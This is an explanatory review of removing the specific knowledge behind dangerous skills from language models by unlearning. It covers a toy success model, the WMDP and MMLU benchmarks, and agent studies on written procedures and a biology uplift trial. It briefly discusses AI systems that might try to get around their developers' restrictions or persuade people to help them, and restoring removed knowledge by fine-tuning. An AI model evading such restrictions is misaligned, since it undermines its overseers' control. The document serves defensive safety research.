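# Removing the Enabling Specifics of a Dangerous Skill from a Language Model

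## What does it mean to target the specifics behind a dangerous skill?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer has some chosen piece of knowledge or ability. Researchers first studied it for privacy reasons, as a way to remove a person's data from a model without retraining it. AI safety researchers later adopted it as a defence against misuse, because a model that lacks the knowledge for weapons development or computer intrusion cannot provide it, even if a user tricks the model into trying. A narrow version of this proposal assumes that a dangerous skill consists mostly of ability that harmless work also needs, plus a small amount of specific knowledge, and would remove only that knowledge.

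Diagnosing Wilson disease, a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain, is a harmless skill with the same structure. Suppose a doctor or a model reads the notes on a nineteen-year-old with abnormal liver tests and a tremor. Most of the work of diagnosis has little to do with Wilson disease. It takes careful reading, some physiology, the habit of ruling out common causes such as viral hepatitis, and the suspicion that a single illness might explain both the liver problem and the tremor. But someone who reasons well can still miss the diagnosis without knowing a few specific facts: that the disorder exists, that it can leave a brownish ring at the edge of the cornea, and that a low level of a blood protein called ceruloplasmin points towards it.

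Diagnosis of this kind is a composite skill, meaning that it needs several abilities and pieces of knowledge together and can fail if one is missing. The reading, reasoning and basic science are general abilities, which harmless and harmful tasks share. The items about the copper, the ring and the protein stand in for enabling specifics, which are the particular techniques, facts, vulnerabilities or protocols that a dangerous task needs and most harmless tasks do not. Some harmless tasks do need them. Ceruloplasmin also comes up in other disorders, and much real hazardous knowledge is dual-use, serving both harmless and harmful purposes.

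Unlearning could then either make the model bad at diagnosis or remove only the handful of items. Both would make the model miss Wilson disease, but only the second would leave it able to recognise hepatitis. Standard definitions of unlearning do not settle which to aim for. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) requires that the changed system no longer show or retain what the forget data demonstrate, and that its performance on unrelated tasks stay the same. Neither requirement covers tasks like recognising hepatitis, which are related to what should be forgotten but not part of it, and these are the tasks on which the two targets differ.

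### Where a model's knowledge sits, and how unlearning changes it

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Pretraining sets these weights by training the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and the model picks up knowledge and abilities along the way. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen material, usually to steer the model towards a task or a manner of answering. Facts about copper and the ability to read English end up in the same weights, so a developer can't remove knowledge of Wilson disease by deleting a file. Instead, the developer can remove the relevant text before pretraining (data filtering) or alter the weights afterwards (unlearning).

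Models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain of thought. For example, to compute (7 − 4) × 7, a model first writes that 7 − 4 = 3 and then multiplies by 7 to get 21. Writing out the steps lets the model combine items it has never seen together.

Most unlearning methods are themselves a kind of fine-tuning, and they use two bodies of data. The forget set holds the material whose effect should disappear; the retain set holds the material on which performance should stay the same. Training then minimises a sum of the form

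L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where the first term falls as the model loses its grip on the forget set, the second rises as the model drifts from its old behaviour on the retain set, and α sets how much the second counts. For the narrow target in the medical example, the forget set would contain articles on Wilson disease and the retain set would contain, among other things, the rest of liver medicine.

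In privacy work, the forget and retain sets divide up the actual training data. For dangerous capabilities, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the sets are only examples of what the model should and should not be able to do, and they need not match any of the training text. The unlearning method therefore has to generalise from the examples to the rest of the dangerous knowledge without also removing knowledge the model should keep. With a narrow target, it can generalise only a little before it removes too much.

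What an unlearned model has to withstand depends on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through an interface the developer controls. The developer can unlearn the dangerous knowledge before releasing the model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as security professionals. When a developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone can fine-tune it further to try to restore the lost knowledge.

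### The model that never learned it

Unlearning is usually judged against a model that never saw the forget data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, applied this standard to 200 invented authors, each described in 20 questions and answers. They fine-tuned a model on all of them and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20. Because the authors do not exist, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. They also trained a "retain model" without the authors to be forgotten, and used a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model favoured true answers over false ones to the same degree as the retain model. None of the four methods they tried forgot effectively by this measure. Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to capabilities, using an "oracle model" trained on the original pretraining data minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability.

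Such a model shows what ordinary ignorance looks like. A model trained without any text on Wilson disease would still discuss the nineteen-year-old in fluent English and would probably suggest a more common illness. A model that breaks down or declines to answer has changed in some way other than becoming ignorant. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports both behaviors in tests on the invented authors. One unlearning method produced unrelated gibberish, and another consistently produced refusals that the retain model was unlikely to give.

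The standard also gives an exact distinction between the two targets. Let D be the pretraining text, K the part of D that teaches the skill, and S the much smaller part of K that contains the enabling specifics. Unlearning the whole skill aims for a model like one trained on D without K, while unlearning the specifics removes only the effect of S. In the medical case, K is a large share of medical text and S is the literature on one disease. The narrow target doesn't cover anything a model could work out from D without S.

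An unlearned model should match the reference model's answers, but it should also be as slow to relearn the removed ability. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave nearly identical outputs, and fine-tuned both on Korean. The imitator learned Korean much faster than the oracle. A parallel experiment, with multiplication and division as the abilities to forget, had the same result. Two models can therefore behave alike while one still has the removed ability in its weights. These experiments tested whole abilities, though, so they do not show whether a few specific facts would also remain.

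### Facts, procedures, skills and tendencies

*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a LessWrong post by Stephen Casper, was an early attempt to categorize what unlearning might remove. Casper proposed that models in high-stakes settings should know only what their application requires. A developer might achieve this through "passive" scoping, which keeps a list of wanted abilities and lets the model forget everything else, or "active" scoping, which removes a list of unwanted ones. Removing enabling specifics is a form of active scoping in which the list is very short.

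The post at first named two kinds of thing to remove: facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. Thomas Kwa commented that coding knowledge "doesn't reduce to a list of facts" but still seems possible to remove. Casper then added skills as a third category and credited Kwa. Another commenter, Gabe M, suggested something close to the narrow proposal. He expected the harmful part of a field like biotechnology to be small, and perhaps self-contained enough to remove without damaging the rest, though he granted that this depends on how dual-use general knowledge is.

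Facts are the easiest of these to write down, since many of them state a relation between two things, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris." Much unlearning research has dealt only with facts. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) uses the example of a question about Stephen King's first published novel. In the model's reply, only the word "Carrie" states the fact to be forgotten, while the other words reflect general language ability that should be kept. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) breaks a concept into simple relations like the Eiffel Tower one, but notes that these may fail to capture procedural knowledge.

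*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes factual knowledge, which covers definitions, concepts and relationships, from procedural knowledge, which covers reusable steps and strategies. A model can have one without the other. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Current models don't make this mistake, but the distinction still holds.

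There is also some evidence that models learn facts and procedures differently. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there. A document that helped with one calculation tended to help with others of the same type, and many of the influential documents showed how to carry out the method. The mathematics was simple (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), and the documents were a small sample of the training data. If the pattern holds more widely, a forget set for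 a fact can consist of the documents that state it, but the text from which a model learns a procedure also supports many of its other abilities.

An item is an enabling specific if few harmless tasks need it, whether it is a fact or a procedure. A laboratory protocol is a procedure, but it can be an enabling specific because it may be useful for almost nothing except one task. The fact that the liver filters blood is part of general ability, since much of medicine uses it.

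A skill is proficiency at a task, and it draws on both facts and procedures. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that writing Python requires knowing Python's syntax, and that a developer could remove that knowledge. This answers Kwa's remark, which might seem to count against removing skills by removing their specifics. A programmer's skill includes more than syntax rules, but it may still fail without them, particularly in a niche language whose rules nobody could guess from other languages. The narrow proposal requires only that the skill depend on these specifics, whatever else it consists of.

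A model's tendencies, meaning what it is inclined to do, differ from its knowledge. A model that refuses to discuss Wilson disease may know all about it. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, used an objective designed for hazardous knowledge to try to reduce a model's tendency to produce abusive language. It lowered toxicity by only 2–3%, while an objective they built for toxicity lowered it by 6–24%. Their own method for removing knowledge did badly on one of four models, so the result is better evidence that the two problems differ than that either has a reliable solution.

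### What WMDP and MMLU measure

Two multiple-choice tests dominate this research. MMLU, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and unlearning researchers use it to check that a model has kept its general knowledge. One of its medical questions describes a man whose blood calcium is low after surgeons removed his thyroid, and the test-taker must choose which of four blood vessels was damaged. Answering even this one question requires ordinary reading, the textbook fact that small glands beside the thyroid regulate calcium, and the more specific fact of which artery supplies them.

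WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has the same four-option format and tests for the knowledge that unlearning should remove. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, working with specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. It has 4,157 questions, according to one edition of the paper. Publishing a test of dangerous information would spread that information, so the questions cover its precursors, neighbours and components. They test expert knowledge that falls between elementary science, which Li, Pan and colleagues think a model should keep, and the most sensitive material, which they excluded. To check that the published questions were a reasonable substitute, they compared scores on them with scores on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive. Models did about equally well on both sets, before and after unlearning. That supports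 using WMDP as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in general, though its labels do not reliably separate enabling specifics from ordinary science.

Blind guessing gets 25% right on questions with four options, so Atil and colleagues rescale accuracy R as (R − 0.25) / 0.75, which puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. After rescaling, the biology score falls from 0.54 to 0.06 and the MMLU score from 0.45 to 0.43. The MMLU figure warrants some caution when the target is narrow. A loss of 30 points in two of the 57 subjects would lower the average across subjects by only about one point, and one would expect the damage in the subjects nearest the target.

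Neither test measures a composite skill. The correct answer is among the choices, so a model only has to recognise it. Each question also checks just one item, while a real task needs many in the right order. Suppose a task requires ten items and a model has each with probability 0.9, independently. It would score about 90% on questions about the items but would have all ten only about 35% of the time. Li and colleagues likewise note that a model with a high WMDP score may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon requires.

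They treat a low score as more informative, since a model that does poorly probably lacks knowledge that misuse would need. But a model would also score near 25% if it had merely become incoherent on the subject or reluctant to pick the right letter. So they trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers off the unlearned models' internal activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance.

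## Why aim at the specifics rather than at the skill?

A composite skill can fail if a single item is missing. This is why a low WMDP score is informative, and why removing only the specifics can block a dangerous skill. A developer could also block the skill by damaging the model's general ability, but harmless users would miss that ability far more than the specifics.

Google DeepMind already reasons this way about its own tests. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the information in its multiple-choice questions on weapons-related science as "necessary, but not sufficient" to help someone cause harm. Unlearning the specifics would deliberately remove information that a model needs to give such help.

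### Five premises

The argument works only if the specifics are necessary to the dangerous task, few in number, separable from general ability, identifiable in advance, and hard to recover once removed.

An item is necessary if the goal can't be reached without it. The fact about ceruloplasmin is not necessary for diagnosing Wilson disease, because a doctor who has never heard of the protein could still find the disease by measuring the copper in a liver sample. Removing the fact would slow the diagnosis but not prevent it.

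Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, consider this premise for AI systems that might try to get around their developers' restrictions. They treat unlearning as one possible part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Some strategies need particular facts. A system that knows nothing about a server's operating system may be unable to carry out certain attacks on the server, however capable it is otherwise. But a system could also persuade someone to help it, and narrow removal does nothing to a skill like persuasion, which doesn't depend on any particular fact. Clymer and colleagues think it might be impossible to remove the skills behind such strategies without also damaging general reasoning. They rate the maximum strength of a safety argument from unlearning as weak to moderate, and would combine it with others.

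In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) is more optimistic and argues that most skills, like writing Python, rest on information that a developer could remove. Another example is writing recursive functions, which call themselves. This takes knowledge of certain patterns, and Roger doubted that the models of the time could reinvent them, especially without space to write out their reasoning. But programmers also use recursion for many kinds of harmless work, so knowledge can be necessary to a skill without being an enabling specific.

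The number of specifics to remove depends on how much a developer wants to block. One task might need five items, but a thousand such tasks could need up to 5,000. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports experiments on facts from WMDP and concludes that full safety in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Those could still be a small share of what a large model has learned. If they aren't, the text containing the specifics is nearly as large as the text that teaches the whole skill, and targeting the specifics loses its advantage over targeting the skill.

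The CIR method also relies on the specifics being separable. It changes only the internal representations particular to the facts in question, which are assumed to be fairly rare, and leaves alone those that many kinds of text share. On WMDP it reportedly disrupted the model's other performance 30 times less than earlier methods. That is encouraging for isolated facts, but dangerous and harmless tasks in the same field are harder to separate because they share vocabulary and ways of reasoning. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), standard unlearning methods therefore spread their changes through shared weights and make the model worse at legitimate science.

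The model may also have learned more from the forget set than the facts stated there. The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) uses "derived capability" for a competence that comes from the forget set but extends well beyond its examples, such as a reasoning skill learned from worked solutions. A method that removed the forget set's whole influence would have to remove derived capabilities too, including any needed for harmless tasks. If the specifics can't be separated from these capabilities, a developer can't remove the specifics without lowering the model's general ability.

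Removing specifics also requires knowing which ones to remove. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "bottleneck assessments", which test a model for the specific capabilities whose absence, experts believe, keeps attackers from causing severe harm. If the experts are right, these capabilities are natural targets for unlearning. The paper's example is laboratory skill, though, and a model can supply only the part of that skill that can be put into words.

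Google DeepMind looked for the costly parts of cyberattacks by studying more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. It split each attack into seven phases and asked specialists to estimate the cost of each phase. These estimates help show where AI assistance would matter most, but a phase is much broader than a single fact, and developers can't identify the bottlenecks of new attacks from past ones. A developer who identifies the specifics wrongly will either leave the dangerous skill working or remove extra material to be safe, which moves the target back towards the whole skill.

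If the model can easily work out the removed specifics, or a user can supply them, removal does little more than delay an attacker. Roger expects biology, and virology in particular, to be very hard to rediscover from scratch, but thinks a model could probably rediscover known classes of software vulnerability given enough time to think.

### A toy model of the argument

A small mathematical model makes it easier to see how these premises interact. It is an illustration devised for this purpose, with invented numbers, and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose that a dangerous task takes n general steps, each of which the AI model gets right with probability a. The task also needs k specifics. The AI model knows each one with probability q, and if it doesn't know one, it works it out with probability r. The chance that it has any given specific is then q + (1 − q)r. If all of these events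 are independent, the probability of success is

P = a^n × (q + (1 − q)r)^k.

The formula treats every specific as necessary, so the task fails if any one is missing. Separability means that a developer can lower q without lowering a. The variable r measures how easily the model recovers what it has lost.

With a = 0.98, n = 20 and k = 5, the general steps alone succeed with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. A harmless twenty-step task that needs none of the specifics has the same success rate. Successfully removing the specifics lowers q from 0.95 to 0.05. Attacking general ability instead leaves q at 0.95 and lowers a to 0.90.

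| | Dangerous task, r = 0.1 | Dangerous task, r = 0.8 | Harmless 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Specifics removed | 0.00004 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| General ability damaged | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When the model can rarely work out the missing specifics, removing them makes the dangerous task fail almost every time and doesn't affect the harmless one. Damaging general ability instead makes the harmless task fail most of the time, and the dangerous task still succeeds about one time in ten.

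When r is 0.8, however, the dangerous task still succeeds in nearly a quarter of attempts after removal. A user who could make ten independent attempts and recognise a success would have about a 93% chance of getting at least one. Damaging general ability would make the dangerous task succeed less often than removing the specifics would, but it would still ruin the harmless task.

A clumsy attempt to remove the specifics can make a model reason worse, and the damage adds up over a long task. If removal also lowers the per-step success rate a from 0.98 to 0.96, the success rate on the harmless task falls from 0.67 to 0.44. A test that checked one step at a time would show a loss of only two percentage points.

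Under the formula, the developer does not have to identify all five specifics. Removing just one, with r = 0.1, lowers the dangerous task's success rate from 0.53 to 0.08, because that item is now missing most of the time. This holds only if the task cannot be done without that item. If the task can also be done using five other specifics that the developer overlooked, the success rate stays at about 0.53.

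Real steps are not fully independent, but some evidence supports treating them as if they were. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, on 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. A task made up of many subtasks would produce this pattern if failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. Ord calls the finding suggestive and leaves a formal statistical comparison to later work.

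Two later papers found that the failure rate was not constant. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. Most of the models declined more steeply than they would have if steps failed independently. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. In both papers, agents tended not to recover after a mistake. Since this affects long tasks of every kind, it should change the absolute numbers in the toy model more than the comparison between the two targets.

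The assumption that the specifics are independent matters much more. A model that can work out one missing item may be able to work out the others by the same kind of reasoning. In the extreme case, it recovers either all of them or none. If it has a 10% chance of recovering them all, it succeeds at the dangerous task about 7% of the time after removal, compared with 0.004% in the table. The table's figure comes from multiplying five small probabilities, which is valid only if recovering one item doesn't change the chance of recovering the others.

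Models are also improving, which moves a towards 1. METR found in 2025 that the length of task agents could complete was doubling about every seven months, and Ord points out that a failure rate halving over the same period would explain this. In the toy model, removing the specifics remains almost as effective when r is 0.1, since even perfect general ability raises the dangerous task's success rate only from 0.00004 to 0.00006. Clymer and colleagues rate unlearning as strong on scalability because some strategies need particular facts however capable the system is. But better general ability probably raises r as well. Roger expects more capable models to rediscover more of what a developer removes, and does not expect the approach to reduce the risk from radically superintelligent systems.

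### Harmless knowledge in dangerous combinations

Barez and colleagues object that a harmful capability can emerge from pieces of knowledge that are each harmless. They describe knowledge as fairly localised in a model and capabilities as dependent on many pieces of knowledge interacting, sometimes across fields. For example, a model might reconstruct a security exploit by combining basic programming concepts, none of which would seem to belong in a forget set.

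A commenter called aog raised much the same worry in 2023 under scasper's post on deep forgetting. The commenter wrote that if developers could trace a hazard to individual training documents, they could leave those documents out. The harder case is a model that learns to conduct cyberattacks from ordinary computer science textbooks.

In the toy model, this objection could mean that the dangerous task needs no specifics, so k is zero and there is nothing narrow to remove. It could also mean that the task needs specifics but the model can assemble them from what it still knows, so r is high. Either would defeat the proposal. Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger with hypothetical cases but don't measure how often it would arise.

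A capability can combine many pieces and still depend on a particular one. The narrow proposal also assumes that capabilities are combinations, which is why it expects a missing piece to matter. Whether it does depends on whether the remaining pieces can replace it, and some facts are hard to reach by reasoning. For example, someone who knows that copper builds up in Wilson disease, and that ceruloplasmin carries copper in the blood, might well guess that patients have too much ceruloplasmin, when they usually have too little. A person would normally learn this from a measurement or a textbook.

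Removal may also help even when the model can rebuild the knowledge. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, replying to aog, suggested that the model might then have to reason explicitly in its chain of thought, where developers could monitor the reasoning more easily. Roger makes a similar case for removing knowledge of known classes of vulnerability, even though a model could probably rediscover them. This benefit depends on someone reading the reasoning, which a developer can do for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one.

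### Specifics that defenders also need

The other main objection is that the specifics are themselves dual-use. Secure coding requires knowledge of vulnerabilities, because a programmer who has never heard of a type of flaw won't know to check for it. Removing this knowledge would make a model worse at defence as well as attack. Barez and colleagues add that removal can create blind spots in a model's own safety, because a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones in new settings.

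The toy model gives a rough estimate of how much removal impairs harmless tasks. With r = 0.1, a harmless twenty-step task that needs just one of the five specifics succeeds 64% of the time before removal and 10% afterwards. For this task, narrow removal is about as destructive as damaging general ability. Its advantage depends on how few harmless tasks need any of the specifics. If 2% of them do, average success across all harmless tasks falls by only about one percentage point. If half of them do, it falls from 65% to 38%.

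Hazardous knowledge is therefore a much better target for removal when only a small group of specialists needs it, particularly if those specialists can use a different model. Common classes of vulnerability are a worse target because they are part of a programmer's ordinary education, and removing knowledge of them would hurt a great deal of harmless work.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to produce both models in one training run. The method concentrates the chosen knowledge in one set of weights, which the developer can disable in the public version. The experiments removed harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge (Spanish, or the biology in Wikipedia) from models too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The arrangement looks feasible, but the experiments don't show that it would remove a dangerous skill from a large model.

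Roger would likewise leave knowledge of vulnerabilities in models that work on cybersecurity. That leaves the problem of deciding who may use those models. Suppose a developer wants to help students with capture-the-flag exercises, in which they practise breaking into specially prepared systems, without helping criminals attack real ones. Both groups may need the same knowledge, and Roger concedes that removing information can't help in this case.

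*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) responds to the dual-use problem by keeping the knowledge. Its method trains a model both to refuse a hazardous question and to predict the hazardous answer. The aim is a model that refuses selectively and stays useful for legitimate science. The paper also warns that an unlearned model's wrong answers may still contain usable hazardous information. Its own method, however, leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, which may be acceptable for a hosted model but is much riskier for an open-weight one.

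## How much of a dangerous skill depends on its specifics?

The toy model assumes that a skill fails without its specifics, so it can't show whether real skills do. Experiments can test this by giving a model the specifics and measuring how much better it performs (a supply test), or by removing them and measuring how much worse it performs (a removal test).

The two tests can give different results for the same skill. A liver specialist gains nothing from a page about ceruloplasmin because she already knows the material, but she would miss cases of Wilson disease if she forgot it. A student who has never heard of the protein would gain a lot from the page but has nothing to forget. The diagnosis depends on knowing about ceruloplasmin equally in both cases.

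In the toy model, the same 20-step task has five specifics, and r, the chance of working out a missing one, stays at 0.1. Supplying the specifics raises q, the chance that the language model knows each one, to 1, and removing them lowers q to 0.05.

| Chance of knowing each specific beforehand | Success rate beforehand | Change if supplied | Change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | +67 points | 0 |
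| 50% | 3% | +63 points | −3 points |
| 95% | 53% | +14 points | −53 points |
| 100% | 67% | 0 | −67 points |

In every row, the gain and the loss add up to about 67 points, the difference between having all five specifics and having almost none. That sum measures how much the task depends on its specifics, whether or not the model knows them. A supply test alone mostly measures what the model lacks, so a small gain may mean that the task needs few specifics or that the model already has them.

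Real tests also introduce errors. Supplied text can distract a model or contain general advice along with the specifics. A removal method can damage general ability, which makes the skill look more dependent on specifics than it is, or leave some of the knowledge in the weights, which makes it look less dependent. WMDP scores fall after unlearning, but that removal test measures question answering rather than a composite skill. Leaving the specifics out of pretraining would be a cleaner removal test, though far more expensive than adding text to a prompt.

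### Giving agents written procedures

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a large supply test on harmless work. It gave AI agents written procedures for 84 tasks in 11 fields, from spreadsheets to seismology. Each procedure came as a "Skill", a folder of instructions that could also contain scripts, templates and worked examples. A Skill had to apply to a whole class of tasks and could not include the solution to any one of them. Seven combinations of model and agent software attempted every task with and without the Skills, and automatic checks graded the results. On average, the Skills raised the pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, which the paper reports as a gain of 16.2 points.

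One of the tasks required pivot tables, which summarise data in a spreadsheet. Without the Skill, an agent filled in the source data correctly but couldn't create the tables. It had the general ability to do most of the work but lacked a specific procedure, like the doctor who reasons well but has never heard of Wilson disease. The paper reports an improvement on this task of 85.7 points in one set of results and 38.9 in another, so the gain on any single task deserves little weight.

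The gains were largest in healthcare, where the pass rate rose by 51.9 points, from 34.2% to 86.1%, and smallest in software engineering, where it rose by 4.5 points, from 34.4% to 38.9%. The healthcare figure is based on only two tasks, compared with sixteen for software. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the Skills helped most where pretraining had covered the procedures poorly. If so, the gain in software engineering was small because the models had already learned most of the many specifics that programming needs.

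The design probably favours large gains, because the reviewers rejected tasks that an agent could solve without procedural guidance and the Skills came from the top quarter by quality. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which describes a more realistic benchmark, notes that almost all the evidence for Skills comes from tests in which somebody has already picked the right one for the task. These results therefore show how much a good procedure helps once someone has found it.

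The study also lacked a comparison with equally long but irrelevant text, so some of the gain could have come from a longer prompt. A third condition partly addresses this. Five of the seven combinations also attempted the tasks after writing their own Skills, and on average they scored 1.3 points lower than with no Skills. Some of these procedures were too vague to help, such as advice to process the data with a standard software library but no detail on how. In fields such as manufacturing and finance, the models often didn't recognise that they needed specialised knowledge. A model would have the same problem after unlearning, since it can't try to recover an item unless it suspects that something is missing. However, the models wrote these procedures before starting the tasks, so they couldn't use anything they learned from trying them.

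General ability also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 with Skills passed 27.7% of its attempts, more than the larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed without them (22.0%), but Opus 4.5 with Skills passed 45.3%. Even the best combination failed more than half the time, so a good procedure was often not enough. Adding Skills lowered pass rates on 16 of the 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the Skills may have added conflicting or unnecessary guidance to tasks the models already handled well. A supply test can therefore show a loss even when the task needs specifics.

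### A security agent that gained little

A smaller supply test concerns offensive security, which is closer to the skills that developers might want to remove. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent on 15 capture-the-flag challenges. The agent attempted each challenge three times in each of four conditions, which differed in the amount of written procedure but used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same tools.

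| Written material | Length in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Successes in 45 attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 | 77.8% |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 | 82.2% |
| Structured procedures | 17,253 | 38 | 84.4% |
| Both, plus guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 | 86.7% |

The fullest documentation was about 60 times as long as the shortest and produced four more successes, a gain of 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.8 to 24.6). The interval includes both zero and the average gain of 16.2 points in *SkillsBench*, so the procedures may have had no effect on this agent, or they may have helped it as much as they helped the agents in that study.

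The sample was too small to tell these apart. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 77.8% to 86.7% would require roughly 285 attempts per condition, over six times as many as the agent made. There was also a ceiling effect, because an agent that already succeeds 77.8% of the time can gain at most 22.2 points. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge both limits and their use of a single model, and they don't claim to have shown that the procedures have no effect.

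The model may also have seen some of the challenges before. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026), which appears to describe the original experiment, notes that the challenges came partly from public material that may overlap with the model's training data, and that the model solved several of them in every condition. A supply test can't distinguish a model that already knows the material from one that doesn't need it.

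For narrow removal, the high pass rate without any written procedure matters more than the small gain. If the agent remembered the necessary specifics from training, removing them could make it fail most of the challenges. If it worked them out during the attempt, it could probably do so again after unlearning, and removal would achieve much less.

### Finding the procedure by trial

Chacko and colleagues favour the second explanation. They propose that written procedures help less when an agent gets quick, reliable feedback from its surroundings, because it can then learn by trial and error what the procedure would have told it. They say feedback is most useful when the same action always has the same result, and when that result is structured and arrives soon enough for the agent to change course. The security agent's tools met all these conditions, and the agent could confirm within seconds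 whether an attempt had succeeded.

Suppose an agent programming in a niche language has lost five keywords but can think of ten plausible candidates for each. If it can test one keyword at a time, it needs 5.5 tries per keyword on average, or about 28 in all. If it learns only whether the whole program works, it needs about 50,000 tries on average to find the right one among 100,000 combinations. Trial and error is therefore far more practical when the agent gets feedback on each step. Even then, the right keyword has to be among the candidates, because an error message may show that a guess is wrong without suggesting a better one.

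The *SkillsBench* results partly fit this hypothesis. Agents gained the least in software engineering, where they can run their code and read the errors. But models see a lot of code in pretraining, so prior knowledge would also explain this result. Cybersecurity fits less well, because agents gained 23.2 points there, well above the overall average. The eight cybersecurity tasks were mostly defensive, such as repairing vulnerable software and auditing its components. Agents may have had poorer feedback on these tasks than the agent in the 180 runs had, or more room to improve, since their pass rate without Skills was only 20.8%.

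There is stronger evidence that feedback matters in general. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested an agent on building engineering models in Simulink, a program for simulating physical systems. On ten tasks that the agent had done well, it was stopped from running simulations but could still build, inspect and compile the models. The agent's overall score fell from 78.46 to 7.88, and it did worse on all ten tasks. An agent can evidently depend heavily on checking its work. However, the experiment didn't vary the written procedures, so it can't show whether feedback replaces them.

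Testing the hypothesis requires varying the written procedures and the format of tool output in the same experiment. If it is right, agents that receive raw text from their tools should gain more from written procedures than agents that receive structured results on the same tasks. Chacko and colleagues published this prediction in May 2026. They said that no existing benchmark tested it, and proposed a harder set of security tasks that would.

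If it holds, r in the toy model depends on the agent's tools as well as on the language model. Unlearning that looks effective when a model answers in a single reply might fail once the model can run programs and try again. A removal test should therefore give the model the tools and number of attempts a real user would have.

### Written knowledge and hands-on skill

Agents in these experiments worked entirely on computers. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample sterile or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. People learn it by doing or watching and can't fully put it into words. If this knowledge is essential, a dangerous laboratory skill has a third component besides general ability and written specifics.

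The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model a virology workflow. One group could use the internet without language models, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received written protocols or human guidance. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

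Only 4 of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The trial was too small for success rates this low, because Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting 40.4% to succeed with models and 18.8% without. They later estimated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task with model access, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

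The models did seem to help people get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with language models than without them. The group with language models also completed cell culture, which involves keeping living cells healthy outside the body, at a higher rate (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

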